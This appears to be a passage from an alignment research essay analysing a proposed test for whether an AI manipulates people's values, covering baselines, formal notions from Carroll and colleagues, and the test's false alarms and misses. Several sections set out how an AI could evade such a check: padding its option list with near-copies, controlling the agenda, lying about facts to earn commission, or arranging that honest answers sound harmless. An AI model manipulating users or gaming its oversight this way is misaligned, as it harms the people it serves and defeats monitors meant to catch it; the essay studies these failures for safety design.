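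Harms thought the idea was promising but replied with a counterexample. A propagandist might give resources to any AI that brainwashes its user into holding certain values. If an instruction to teach the woman philosophy allows the AI some influence over her values, the AI could use that influence to move them toward the propagandist's in exchange for resources. Her values would still change by only an ordinary amount. Comparing where her values end up, as well as how far they move, would detect the crudest version of this trade. It would help less if the propagandist's values were among those that philosophy students often adopt.

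The usual way may also be bad. A new feed that maximised engagement would pass, because most existing feeds do the same. If an AI does something nobody has done before, there is no usual way to compare it with.

### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

Under all the baselines so far, a large change in values counts as suspicious. Another baseline is the values the person would hold if she knew all the relevant facts and had unlimited time to think. The woman in the table might have reached 0.70 under those conditions, in which case the AI's lessons did her good by this measure. Protecting her from the recruiter also counts in the AI's favour, assuming she would not have joined the cult after careful thought. To compute this baseline, an AI would have to predict the outcome of a process that no one has ever gone through.

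Carroll and colleagues call this kind of standard a privileged reward, meaning that the designers pick one set of values as correct and judge everything by it. One of their examples is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. They don't object to a standard that leads to good behaviour, but finding one for complex situations is hard, and choosing it is itself a moral judgement. The person may also be unable to ever hold the ideal values, a possibility their formal model leaves out for simplicity.

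Reflection may not lead a person to a single set of values that an AI could predict. Byrnes stresses in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a person's goals are under-determined and easy to manipulate. Armstrong's billionaire could reflect for years and end up devoted to either animals or his home town, depending on what he heard first. An AI that chooses how the imagined reflection goes would therefore also be choosing the baseline.

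Even with a single correct answer, the comparison uses only the values the person ends up with. If she would reach 0.70 after years of thought and an AI rewires her brain to 0.70 this afternoon, the measured shift is zero. Harms gives a milder case. On Monday he wants to be someone who will feel like exercising on Tuesday, but he does not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. He thinks a corrigible AI should not change what he will want on Tuesday.

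Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole path along which a person's values develop. Among other things, the path should be coherent, well informed, "reflectively endorsed" and "bounded against manipulation". The rewiring would presumably fail, since it bypasses the person's thinking. But to apply the last condition, someone must already be able to recognise manipulation.

### Eight ways to align an AI with someone who changes

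Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper puts several of these baselines into one formal model and compares them. The usual model of an AI's decisions is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world *s*, the actions *a*, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function R that scores each step. The paper adds a set Θ of cognitive states θ that the person could be in. The AI's action now affects both the world and the person, through

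T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability of moving to world *s′* and cognitive state θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can be good according to one and bad according to another. If no policy is best according to all of them, the problem is "normatively ambiguous". Bob's is, because his original self wants the AI never to show him conspiracy content and his converted self wants it always to.

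An AI designer then has to decide whose evaluations count. The paper works through eight answers:

| Notion of alignment | Whose values judge each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at that moment | the AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | those she ends up with | any influence she later approves of is allowed |
| Initial reward | those she started with | she gets stuck, or ends up like Derek |
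| Natural shifts | those she would have had under inaction | Derek still becomes a miserable poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | hers at that moment, as long as they develop as under inaction | often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | hers at that moment, looking one step ahead | the AI serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one set that the designers consider correct | somebody has to choose it, and it can still drive her away from it |
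| Unambiguous desirability | every set she could come to hold | often only inaction is allowed |

An AI that looks only one step ahead produces clickbait because it gets a good rating now, and the AI does not take into account the user's later loss of trust. Looking further ahead prevents this but makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as converting Bob, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes the problem.

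They introduce the last notion themselves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the total reward that the person in cognitive state θ would expect. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any θ without making it worse for another. Inaction is a minimum standard here. The person's values may move as far as they like from what they would have been, provided that every self she could become thinks the result at least as good as having no AI. The philosophy lessons could pass this test, though they would fail a strict comparison with the null policy.

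The drawback is that every possible self has a veto. Bob's original self rightly vetoes conspiracy content. But if an AI could turn a viewer into a paperclip fanatic, the fanatic is one of the viewer's possible selves even if the AI never makes that change, and vetoes every policy that would lead to fewer paperclips than inaction. In the vote that Christiano and colleagues proposed, the other selves would outnumber the fanatic.

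Three of the eight notions use inaction. One of them, natural shifts, does not prevent bad influence, and the other two often leave the AI with no permitted action. Carroll and colleagues still think the inaction policy is useful for theoretical analysis, though they concede that it is hard to say what inaction would mean for a real system. Where this is especially hard, they advise more caution about influence. They write that if an AI can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

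Their examples are tiny and meant to show that each notion can fail, so they give little evidence of how often each would. The authors are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count when someone changes. But they doubt there is a single right answer. They assumed throughout that the AI knew exactly how a person's values would respond to it, which a real AI would also have to learn.

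Formal definitions of harm require the same choice of comparison. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens and colleagues judge whether an act was harmful only relative to an alternative, which they call the default action. They give no general method for choosing it. They considered using the worst result over all possible defaults, but found this undesirable in every example they tried. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues compare a person's situation with a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Whether failing to help someone counts as harm then depends on the level chosen, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about it, for example in cases of euthanasia.

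## Which options are counted, and whose

Comparing the chosen action with the average over rejected options means that designers don't have to pick a default action, but someone, or some search procedure, still has to decide which rejected options to include and how much weight to give each. Two AIs could show the same viewer the same advert, with the same effect on her, and only one might fail the test because their lists of rejected options differed.

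### Ninety-nine copies of one advert

In the example with 100 adverts, the odd one raises the viewer's weight on paperclips from 0.01 to 0.91, far from the mean of 0.019. Now add 99 near-copies of it, which differ only in background colour and affect her in the same way. The list has 199 entries, and 100 of them make her love paperclips. The new mean is

m = (99 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.91) / 199 ≈ 0.46

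Neither the advert nor the viewer has changed, but the paperclip advert is now slightly closer to the mean than the ordinary ones are (0.448 against 0.452). An AI that chose the option with the smallest outlier distance would therefore show her the paperclip advert.

A vote among future selves fails too, since 100 of the 199 now want paperclips. Averaging their ratings fails with just nine extra copies. If each convert gives +100 and everyone else −10, as before, the ten converts contribute +1,000 and the 99 others −990.

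Near-copies of an effective advert can end up among the rejected options without anyone deliberately adding them. Search procedures often concentrate on options close to the best one found so far, so an AI that has found one effective advert may well try it again with different music, wording and colours. Christiano pictured a manipulator that rejects adverts because they would not make the viewer love paperclips, but one that refines its work also rejects many that would have made her love them almost as reliably.

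The designers could merge near-copies and count each group once, but they would then have to define a near-copy. If they group adverts by their effect on the viewer, the original 100 adverts form two groups, the mean is again 0.46, and the manipulative advert no longer stands out, even without padding. So they have to judge similarity by the adverts themselves rather than by their effects. Even then, if the 99 ordinary adverts all happen to be for cars, they may count as one group, with the same result. The designers need a measure of similarity that groups the paperclip adverts together but keeps the ordinary ones separate, and the only apparent reason to choose such a measure is that it gives the right answer.

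### Cats, dogs and the weight of each option

The designers could instead give the options unequal weights:

m = Σ w(a) × v(a)

Here w(a) is the weight of option *a*, and the weights add up to 1. These weights are a prior over actions, meaning probabilities that the designers assign to the actions before looking at their effects. If they give all 100 versions of the odd advert a combined weight of 0.01 and spread the rest over the ordinary ones, the mean returns to 0.019. Equal weights are also a prior, but they let copies change the result because each copy of an option adds to its combined weight.

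A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, who restated the original proposal, showed how much depends on the prior. In the example, an AI has a long list of experiences that would change how much moral weight a person gives to cats relative to dogs. The AI can predict their effects, and it has to decide which ones she has and in what order. The experience at step *t* shifts her towards either cats or dogs by 1/2^t, so earlier experiences have more effect.

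The first experience therefore shifts her by 1/2 and the second by 1/4, and all the later ones together can at most undo the first. If the AI starts with a cat experience, she will never end up keener on dogs than she was at the beginning. After three experiences, there are eight possible shifts, evenly spaced from −7/8 to +7/8. As the sequence gets longer, the possible shifts spread evenly over the range from −1 (all dogs) to +1 (all cats), and their average stays at zero. An AI that has to act on this average will weigh cats against dogs as she did at the start, so it gains little from being able to push her either way.

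This result depends on the list being symmetric. Suppose six in ten of the experiences at every step favour cats, perhaps because people film cats more often. The average shift at step *t* is (0.6 − 0.4)/2^t, and these shifts add up to 0.2 over the whole sequence. On average, she would end up caring more about cats because there are more films of them.

The commenter also considers a single big experience that would shift her by 1 towards cats, with nothing on the list to shift her towards dogs. The commenter says one natural choice is to give equal weight to her eventually having the experience and her never having it. The average then moves by 0.5, but there are other ways to count the same possibilities.

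| Entries on the list | Total weight on having the experience | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Having it eventually; never having it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Having it on day 1, day 2 and so on up to day 99; never having it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Having it; 99 other ways to spend the time | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The commenter suggests giving the experience a smaller weight if creating it would be very complex and weird, and a larger weight if shielding her from it would be. This makes some sense. If everyone she knows is talking about a documentary on cats, only an elaborate effort could keep her from hearing about it, so the average should mostly reflect versions of her who have heard about it. If the AI would have to commission the documentary, the average should mostly reflect versions of her who haven't.

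### What could justify a set of weights

The original argument for treating the adverts equally was that the viewer doesn't much care which one she sees. This is a reason not to favour any advert, but it doesn't settle how to divide ten seconds of screen time into options. She is as indifferent between "a car advert" and "a paperclip advert" as she is among 199 separate adverts, and the two lists give different averages. Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart, so the probabilities it assigns depend on how one describes the possibilities.

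The commenter's remark about complexity suggests giving simpler actions more weight. In one version, an action's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. Adding near-copies of an action then doesn't increase the group's total weight. Picking out one of 100 near-copies takes about 6.6 bits more than describing what they have in common, so each gets about a hundredth of the group's weight. However, the length of a description depends on the language, and simplicity has little to do with honesty, since "You will die if you don't" is shorter than a fair account of the risks.

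Christiano and colleagues presume in favour of whatever happens on average over a large number of situations, but they allow arguments to override this presumption. One such argument, which they needed for their example of people in unusual atmospheres, is that a certain situation most resembles the conditions in which people evolved. They deliberately do not favour whatever would happen by default, because other capable manipulators may already have shaped the default. For environmental changes that nobody designed to mislead, they hope a cautious AI could manage with fairly unsophisticated reasoning. For example, it could isolate people from some changes or agree with other AIs to change things slowly.

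Another comment under Byrnes's post proposes using the person's own values to determine which possible futures are legitimate sources for her values and which are corrupted. But the procedure also defines her values by aggregating over the legitimate futures, so the definition is circular. The commenter accepts this and looks for a stable solution, in which the futures that are legitimate by the aggregated values are the same ones that produced those values.

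The procedure may have several stable solutions. Suppose selves who prefer cats would accept only cat-loving futures as legitimate, and selves who prefer dogs only dog-loving ones. Each group is stable, and the starting weights could determine which one the procedure reaches, so the designers would still need a prior. In the same discussion, Seth Herd considers summing over all possible paths or all desirable ones, and expects that this would be very loose and require judgement calls. That seems right for all of these methods. A prior can make the test robust against simple tricks like recoloured copies, but the designers have to decide which influences on a person are normal.

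### Options that the AI never considers

An AI has too many possible actions to compare them all in practice, and the comparison would not be much use anyway. An AI that controls a screen for ten seconds could show any pattern of coloured dots, and almost all such patterns look like static. The average over all of them is roughly what the viewer would value after ten seconds of static, so the test would in effect compare the AI's choice with doing nothing, and any lesson or argument that affected her at all would stand out.

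The original proposal uses only the options that the AI considered, so it leaves out any that its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide its search, never generate. People's plans have similar gaps, as commenters on Byrnes's post point out. Someone who wants to remember to buy food may think of setting a reminder or tying a string round a finger, but doesn't seriously consider vomiting to get hungrier and buy more. Another commenter suggests that a person plans a trip to the shop with a vocabulary of actions that includes turning left at the light but not brainwashing herself to want only to go there.

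The test fails if the AI's search leaves out harmless options, and training may cause this. An AI rewarded for persuading customers may try many kinds of pitches at first, then gradually spend less time on those that fail. Eventually every pitch it considers may leave the customer at 0.91, as the shoe shop's adverts did, and none of them will stand out. If the AI becomes skilled enough to go straight to its best pitch, the list has one entry, whose outlier distance is zero. The test therefore detects less as the AI gets better at manipulation, unless its developers have kept a record of the options it considered when it was less skilled.

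A penalty on outlier distance also gives the AI an incentive to shape the list. With *k* versions of the odd advert among 99 ordinary ones, the odd advert's outlier distance is

0.9 × 99 / (99 + k)

With one version, the score is 0.891. With 9,801 versions it is 0.009, the same score as an ordinary advert on the original list. A short program could produce the 9,800 copies by changing one pixel at a time. The AI does not have to plan this, because training would favour any search habit that happened to fill the list with copies and so lowered the penalty.

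A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* cites Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View*, which describes three dimensions of power: getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, deciding which issues come up for discussion, and shaping what people want. The commenter was surprised that so much of the discussion concerned direct influence and the shaping of desires, and so little concerned control of the agenda. An AI that controls the list of options controls the agenda for its own assessment. It can also control the agenda for people, for example by letting a woman choose freely among three philosophy courses. The AI's action is then the selection of those three, and its rejected options are the other selections it could have offered her.

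Designers could have someone else write the list of options, such as a panel of people or an older AI model. The AI would then gain nothing by adding options to its own search. But an AI already has at least rough predictions for the options it considered, and it would have to make new ones for an outside list. Whoever writes the list might also miss a gentle alternative that only the AI would have thought of, which would make the chosen action look less avoidable than it was.

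### When a choice may reasonably depend on the menu

Economists debate the related question of whether a rational choice between two things may depend on what else is on offer. Under Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest consistency conditions in their theory of choice, someone who picks *x* and rejects *y* from a short list must not switch to *y* when options are added and *x* is still available. An AI that minimises outlier distance violates this condition. From the list of 100 it picks an ordinary advert and rejects the odd one, and from the list of 199 it does the opposite.

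This does not yet show that the test is unreasonable. The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent by looking only at the choices. One also has to know something external to them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell two of Sen's examples:

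- A guest at a party takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple. If there had been two apples, he would have taken an apple. He thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind.
- A man asks a woman he met a few hours ago to have coffee with him, and she accepts. He adds that they could also smoke marijuana, and she decides to go home. The extra option has told her something about the man.

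Both people violate Chernoff's condition without being irrational. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the menu matters to them in different ways. The guest's rule makes no sense without reference to the tray, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is there. The woman cares what sort of person she is having coffee with, a concern she could state without mentioning any menu, and she uses the menu only as information about that person.

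The sensitivity test also uses the option set mainly as information. If few of the AI's options would make a person love paperclips, that result is suspicious because a careful search for it would explain it better than chance. Its rarity doesn't make the result itself any worse. Showing the only advert out of 10,000 that would convert the viewer is stronger evidence of a search than showing the only one out of two. Adding ninety-nine recoloured copies of that advert to the options doesn't suggest that the conversion was innocent and, if anything, suggests that the AI worked hard on it.

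The available alternatives can also affect how bad an act is. Frightening a patient into taking her medicine is worse if a calm explanation would have worked equally well. But the calm explanation remains an option however many copies of the frightening speech the AI adds. So neither reason for considering the option set justifies letting copies change the result, and the formula's dependence on them is a defect.

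A measure can depend on the whole menu without having this defect. In an example from Luce and Raiffa (1957), which Bhattacharyya and colleagues also discuss, an arbitrator settles a dispute between two parties by looking at how far each falls short of the most they could have got. If some outcomes become unavailable, and the old settlement now gives one party the most she can still get while the other falls well short, the arbitrator changes the settlement so that both fall somewhat short. His decision depends on which outcomes are possible, but adding copies of an outcome would not affect it, because copies change a mean but not the most that either party could have got.

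Describing the options more fully can also remove the apparent inconsistency, because taking an apple and taking the last apple then count as different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues build a general framework of this kind, which specifies for each option when picking it from one menu is indistinguishable, in the relevant respects, from picking it from another. Designers of a sensitivity test could stipulate that picking the odd advert from the list of 100 is the same as picking it from the list with 99 copies. But someone has to decide which respects are relevant. If every change of menu created new options, no choice could be inconsistent with another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that such frameworks do not undermine Sen's argument, since one still needs to know the chooser's motives to judge whether a consistency condition is reasonable.

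Sen's later article, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), gives two reasons why the act of choosing can itself matter. The first is that people may care how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A viewer who drew the paperclip advert at random from a box might end up with the same values as one whose AI picked it for her, but people would still feel differently about the two cases. Outlier distance is the same in both if the adverts are the same. The second reason is that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. This also applies to a planner that runs out of time with only rough predictions for some of its options and none for others, so how quickly it had to act can affect whether its choice stands out.

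### Several manipulators pushing the same way

So far the list has included only one AI's actions. Suppose two companies want the viewer to love paperclips, and each has an AI with the same 100 adverts. Both AIs show her the odd advert, and seeing it once is enough to convert her. If the first AI had shown something else, she would still have seen the odd advert from the second, so her weight on paperclips is 0.91 under all 100 of the first AI's options. The same holds for the second AI. Each AI therefore has an outlier distance of zero, even though together they converted her.

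Christiano raised this problem in his exchange with Wei Dai. He wrote that if one manipulator fails, the other will succeed, so varying a single AI's decision shows no change in the person's preferences. He hoped to deal with this by varying all the decisions at once. He did not know whether that was realistic, but he thought it would probably either work here or fail in more ordinary cases too. Varying all the decisions did not seem much harder to him than varying one, which is already difficult. He also did not think it especially unusual for many manipulators to push someone in the same direction.

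Varying both decisions does work in the example. There are 10,000 pairs of adverts, and 199 of them include the odd one at least once. The mean over all pairs is about 0.028, so the actual result of 0.91 is 0.88 above it. The comparison also shows the effect of each AI separately. If we average over every advert the second AI might have shown, the viewer ends up at 0.91 when the first AI shows its odd advert and at 0.019 when it shows any of its ordinary ones.

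This comparison also weakens as more companies join in. With 69 companies, each choosing from the same 100 adverts, just over half of the possible combinations include the odd advert at least once. The mean is then 0.46, and the converted viewer is no more unusual than an unconverted one. Many manipulators therefore have much the same effect as many copies.

It is also unclear whose decisions "all the decisions" should include. A woman's values would be different if her parents, teachers and friends had made different decisions. If the AI varied everyone's past actions, her actual values would be one unusual result among many, and her upbringing would look like manipulation. Christiano and colleagues propose including adversaries' possible actions. But an AI that could tell an adversary from a friend would already know much of what the test is meant to determine.

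### An attacker as capable as the AI

If the test includes other people's decisions, an AI can protect someone without the protection counting as influence. The cult recruiter had an 80% chance of converting a woman if her AI did nothing and 10% if it helped her, so comparing each option with the null action counted against helping. Suppose the recruiter considered 100 approaches, and only the one he chose had any chance of working. Averaged over his 100 approaches and the AI's two options, the chance that she converts is (0.8 + 0.1)/200, or about 0.5%. Her actual chance is almost 80 percentage points above this average if the AI does nothing and just under 10 above it if the AI helps, so the test now favours helping.

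Christiano and colleagues hope this approach can defend people against a manipulator whose methods nobody can recognise. If the viewer's own AI is as sophisticated as the attacker, it should also be able to predict the effects of the attacker's options. The viewer can then ask it what would have happened if the attacker had chosen differently, and learn that in most of the worlds that look equally good to them, they don't value paperclips.

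The AI may not be able to match the attacker's reasoning. If it has no idea that there could be an attacker, it can't defend anyone. Christiano and colleagues think the AI is more likely to know in general terms that an attacker exists and what the attacker is aiming for, but be unable to work out any particular action the attacker considered. Similarly, someone watching a chess grandmaster play a beginner can predict who will win without predicting a single move. They hope that the abstract reasoning that lets the AI foresee the attacker's success will also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise, which they consider plausible but far from certain.

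The second estimate seems harder to define meaningfully than the first. Suppose the AI estimates what the viewer would have come to value if the paperclip marketer had not shown his advert. If the AI changes only that decision, the marketer still wants paperclips and will show the advert in the next break. If it changes his goal, he may show her an equally effective advert for staplers. This resembles the comparison Dai first had in mind, between manipulators with different aims. If the AI supposes the marketer picked an advert blindly, the viewer probably ends up indifferent to paperclips, which is the comparison the test needs. But that means imagining a marketer who searched for the perfect advert and then ignored what he had found.

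An attacker who knows about the test can also pad the list of options. A marketer could draw up thousands of slightly different paperclip adverts before choosing one. Nearly all his options would then be paperclip adverts, so a viewer who loved paperclips would be a typical result. Weighting the options so that copies don't count extra would help only if the viewer's AI could tell that the adverts were copies, and it may know only that they exist.

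Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the whole approach relies on counterfactuals, meaning claims about how the future could have been. An AI produces these claims in ordinary planning, when it lists its own actions and predicts the result of each. The claims are much harder to obtain when the AI reasons about other agents choosing among their own options, whether adversaries or future copies of itself. Christiano and colleagues think this could well remain an open problem even if researchers learn how to get honest answers from an AI. They had seen no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they could not tell how much existing work on counterfactuals would help.

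## Benign influence flagged and harmful influence missed

The sensitivity test would make mistakes in both directions even if the AI predicted people's future values perfectly, its developers had merged the duplicate adverts, and everyone agreed on the baseline. It would flag some benign influence (false alarms) and pass some harmful influence (misses). These errors occur because the test measures how unusual a person's later values are, and influence can be unusual but benign, or common but harmful. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more manipulation but raise more false alarms.

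### Good influence that looks unusual

An AI manages a woman's messages, and she has time to read only one of 100 letters from friends. Ninety-nine of them would leave the weight she puts on animal welfare at 0.20. The other contains a correct argument that is new to her and would raise the weight to 0.70. The mean across all 100 letters is 0.205, so this letter's outlier distance is 0.495, as it would be for an advert with the same effect. Most people would want the AI to show her the letter. But as Christiano conceded to Dai, the test blocks it unless she specifically wants it, because a correct argument can be as rare as an effective advert.

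Measuring her values much later would help, since other people can discover a correct argument too. Suppose each self who misses the letter has a 5% chance per year of meeting the argument elsewhere and accepting it. After 14 years, just over half of them will have accepted it (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51), and the self who read the letter is no longer unusual. Hardly anyone comes to love paperclips without such an advert, so a self converted by it would still stand out. But catchy mistakes also spread, so a later measurement could miss the influence of a message that taught her one. Waiting also doesn't help with an argument that only this friend would ever have thought of.

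A philosophy course can fail the test because it is much better than the others. Suppose 19 of 20 courses are dull and would leave a student's concern for strangers at 0.35, while the twentieth is excellent and would raise it to 0.60. The excellent course is 0.24 from the mean and the dull ones are 0.01 from it, so an AI that minimises outlier distance enrols her in a dull one, and she learns less of the philosophy she wanted to learn. To avoid this, the AI could compare the course only with others that teach equally well, which it can judge from exam results without referring to the students' values. If ten excellent teachers with different opinions would leave her somewhere between 0.50 and 0.70, then 0.60 is typical.

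Changing a person's values may be the purpose of therapy. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him care less about other people's approval, and after six months the weight he puts on it has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. Most conversations would have left it at 0.8, so the test flags the change even though he asked for it. Outlier distance has no term for his request, but the designers could add one by exempting the value he named and continuing to test the rest. If the sessions also lowered the weight he puts on his family from 0.7 to 0.3, the test would still flag that change.

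This exemption relates to a disagreement in the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. One commenter held that people can consent to manipulation, which then becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching. Another replied that consenting to therapy doesn't mean agreeing in advance that whatever the therapist does counts as help. The difficulty is that values are connected, so a client who comes to care less about approval may also care less about pleasing his parents. A flag could then prompt the AI to ask him about the change instead of stopping the therapy. Seth Herd recommended asking in a similar case, where an AI could make him want to exercise. He said he both wants and doesn't want this, so the AI should ask him when and how to influence him.

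### A closed shop and a story about pigs

Some false alarms disappear if the test ignores changes of plan, as Harms's penalty does. The test then doesn't flag news that a shop is closed, but it does flag intense stories about the suffering of pigs. Harms thinks facts can also be harmful, and one of his worries is an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of them.

Byrnes considered two rules. Under the first, an AI would avoid changing whatever a person is trying to do right now, so it couldn't tell someone going to a shop that the shop was closed. Under the second, it would avoid changing what the person would want after unlimited reflection, but Byrnes didn't know how to give his kind of AI that motive. Harms's rule lies between these two. He divides a planning mind into a model of the world, which can be true or false, and a part that judges how desirable different outcomes are.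 His rule protects only the part that judges outcomes.

The rule deals with the shop completely, because the measured shift in values is zero. The pigs are harder. Suppose a man's concern for pigs is

c = p × w

where *p* is how likely he thinks it is that pigs suffer as people do, and *w* is the weight he puts on such suffering wherever it occurs. Both start at 0.3, so c is 0.09. A lecture on pig brains raises *p* to 0.9 and c to 0.27, and his values haven't changed. A harrowing film raises *w* to 0.9 instead. This also brings c to 0.27, but the film has changed his values. He may give up bacon in either case, so an AI that watches what he eats can't tell which happened.

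It could learn more from his attitude to dogs. If he was already 90% sure that dogs suffer as people do, the film raises his concern for them from 0.27 to 0.81, while the lecture doesn't change it. This check fails if the film creates sympathy only for pigs. Real films also tend to both inform and move people.

Even a clear change of values may not be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses Irving, who makes Tonya feel guilty about something she would prefer to do. If that is seriously immoral, perhaps he isn't manipulating her. By the same reasoning, someone who considers factory farming a grave wrong could call the film moral education. The test can't take this into account, because the shift in values is the same whether or not that person is right. Harms makes a separate exception for cases where the AI needs the pig stories to counteract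 some other pressure on his values. An AI could presumably use them against a campaign of meat adverts.

Separating plans from values therefore keeps the test from flagging ordinary news, or the friend's letter if it only reports a fact about hens. The test can still flag a moral argument or therapy, because these do change values. Plans can also become values over time, which makes the two harder to separate. For example, a man may take up running to lose weight and end up loving it for its own sake.

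### Harm that looks ordinary

Ignoring changes of plan creates a serious problem, because a lie about the shop then scores the same as the truth. Suppose the shop is open, but the AI tells the woman it is closed so that she will buy from a company that pays the AI commission. Her values don't change, so the test doesn't flag the lie. Byrnes mentions someone who tricks another person into unknowingly robbing a bank, which also requires no change in the victim's values.

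Much of what people call manipulation doesn't need to affect a person's values. A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* lists four techniques: picking only the facts that point one way, overstating them, mixing a few false claims into true ones, and attaching a moral that doesn't follow from the story. Of these, only the last needs to affect values.

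Beliefs are easier to check than values, because they can be false. Before acting, the AI could check whether the woman would end up believing anything it predicts is untrue. This would catch the lie about the shop. It would also catch a misleading selection of true facts, if the AI checks what she ends up believing and not only what it tells her. The check depends on the AI reporting its own predictions honestly.

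Threats can pass both checks. A woman who hands over her savings because an AI has threatened her may have accurate beliefs and unchanged values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion, so a test for manipulation arguably needn't catch threats. But anyone who relied on the test to keep people safe would still need another way to catch them.

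Harms's 2024 measure of power contains a possible remedy. It takes how much Alice likes the food she gets when she orders by her own tastes, and subtracts how much she would like what she got if she ordered by randomly chosen tastes. A commenter asked why Harms's AI wouldn't leave Alice's values alone and get her to order pizza every day, because pizza is easiest to provide. Harms answered that her power would then be zero.

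In Harms's example, Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her meals average 70. If she ordered according to random tastes instead, they would average 13.3 by her actual ratings. Her power is the difference, 56.7. If an AI makes her order pizza whatever her tastes are, both averages are 80 and her measured power is zero, although she gets food she likes more on average than before. Harms has since withdrawn the formula because of the error described earlier, but designers can still check whether a person's actions depend on her values, as Turner's reverse test does.

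The test missed the shoe shop and the two companies with the same paperclip advert because every option pushed people the same way. Turner's reverse test catches the shoe shop, but it also flags a nursery school where every possible lesson leaves every child thinking that cruelty is wrong, whatever the child thought before. Most parents would approve of that school. The reverse test can show that a person had no say in the outcome, but someone still has to judge whether the person should have had one.

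**Each step is small.** Suppose the test flags any shift above 0.01, and an AI has 400 conversations with a user, each of which shifts his values by 0.002. The test flags none of them. If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.002 × √400 = 0.04. If they all go the same way, the total is 0.8. The AI's developers could therefore add up the shifts, including their directions, and look for totals much larger than chance would produce. This would catch a slow manipulator, but it would also flag a teacher whose pupil moves steadily in one direction because he is learning.

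Byrnes worries about slow drift in the norms of a whole society. He imagines an AI that wants the universe to be full of hedonium, matter that experiences as much pleasure as possible, and that also wants to follow social norms. It might shift those norms towards hedonium without intending to, while still following them. A test that compares people with what is normal for their time would miss this, because what is normal would shift too. Designers could use the norms of a fixed year instead, but then the AI would have a reason to keep society as it was in that year. Byrnes thinks the AI's respect for norms might lead it to notice the pattern and stop, but he isn't confident of this.

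Herd thought that a user could control an AI's drift by telling it to report anything she might consider manipulative. In his example, an AI that is fond of pink ponies admits that it keeps describing possible futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, and the user can tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that the AI might steer her away from asking, or arrange its behaviour in advance so that the honest answer sounded harmless. Herd answered that an AI whose main motive is to follow instructions would not want to do this. If so, the AI's motives are what prevent manipulation, and the user's questions are useful mainly for settling borderline cases.

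**The AI prevents a welcome change.** A woman who grew up in a strict sect asks an AI for something to read. It considers 50 reading lists. Forty-nine would leave her devotion to the sect at 0.9, and one includes a memoir that would lower it to 0.4. Suppose she would welcome that change, even by her current standards. The AI gives her one of the 49. The mean is 0.89, so her list has an outlier distance of 0.01, compared with 0.49 for the list with the memoir. The test doesn't flag the choice, and a penalty on outlier distance would have made the AI more likely to choose it.

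The comparison uses the most common result as the healthy baseline, so it doesn't measure what she loses by staying the same. Her approval after reading the memoir wouldn't resolve this either, since she would be grateful whether it had freed or brainwashed her. The AI could make better use of its prediction by telling her that one of the lists would probably weaken her faith in the sect. Telling her isn't neutral, because it may itself raise a doubt, but it lets her choose which list to read.

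### When the sane self is the outlier

Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the test makes both errors at once. Humans are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose that slightly different air causes no obvious or immediate problem but slowly makes people lose their minds. This could happen so gradually that an outside observer can't tell anything is wrong, and the eventual consequences are too subtle and too far from present experience to look like a mistake.

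Suppose an AI compares 1,000 possible atmospheres, of which 20 are close enough to normal air to keep a person sane. The other 980 drive her mad. If those 980 all affect her in the same way, her average future self is mad, the sane ones are outliers, and the mad ones win any vote. The AI concludes that careful thought leads to the mad selves' opinions, and normal air appears to be manipulating her.

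The rare result here comes from a rare condition that people need in order to think clearly, whereas in the paperclip case it came from a rare action that a marketer had searched for. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't distinguish the two cases.

They suggest that the AI should reason explicitly about which changes in people's surroundings might cause trouble. It can follow a rule of thumb that individuals and groups should, where possible, go on living in the kinds of conditions they are adapted to, even if it doesn't know why strange air drives people mad. When something has to change, the AI looks for the new conditions most like the old ones. This presumption overrides the average, so the 20 sane selves count for more than the 980 mad ones.

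The remedy depends on the AI recognising which resemblances matter. New wallpaper, for example, is a departure from the conditions in which humans evolved, but it is harmless. The remedy also depends on people thinking best in the conditions they are adapted to, which may be true of air but is less obvious for social life. A strict version of the rule would treat literacy as a hazard, because our distant ancestors had no writing or schools.

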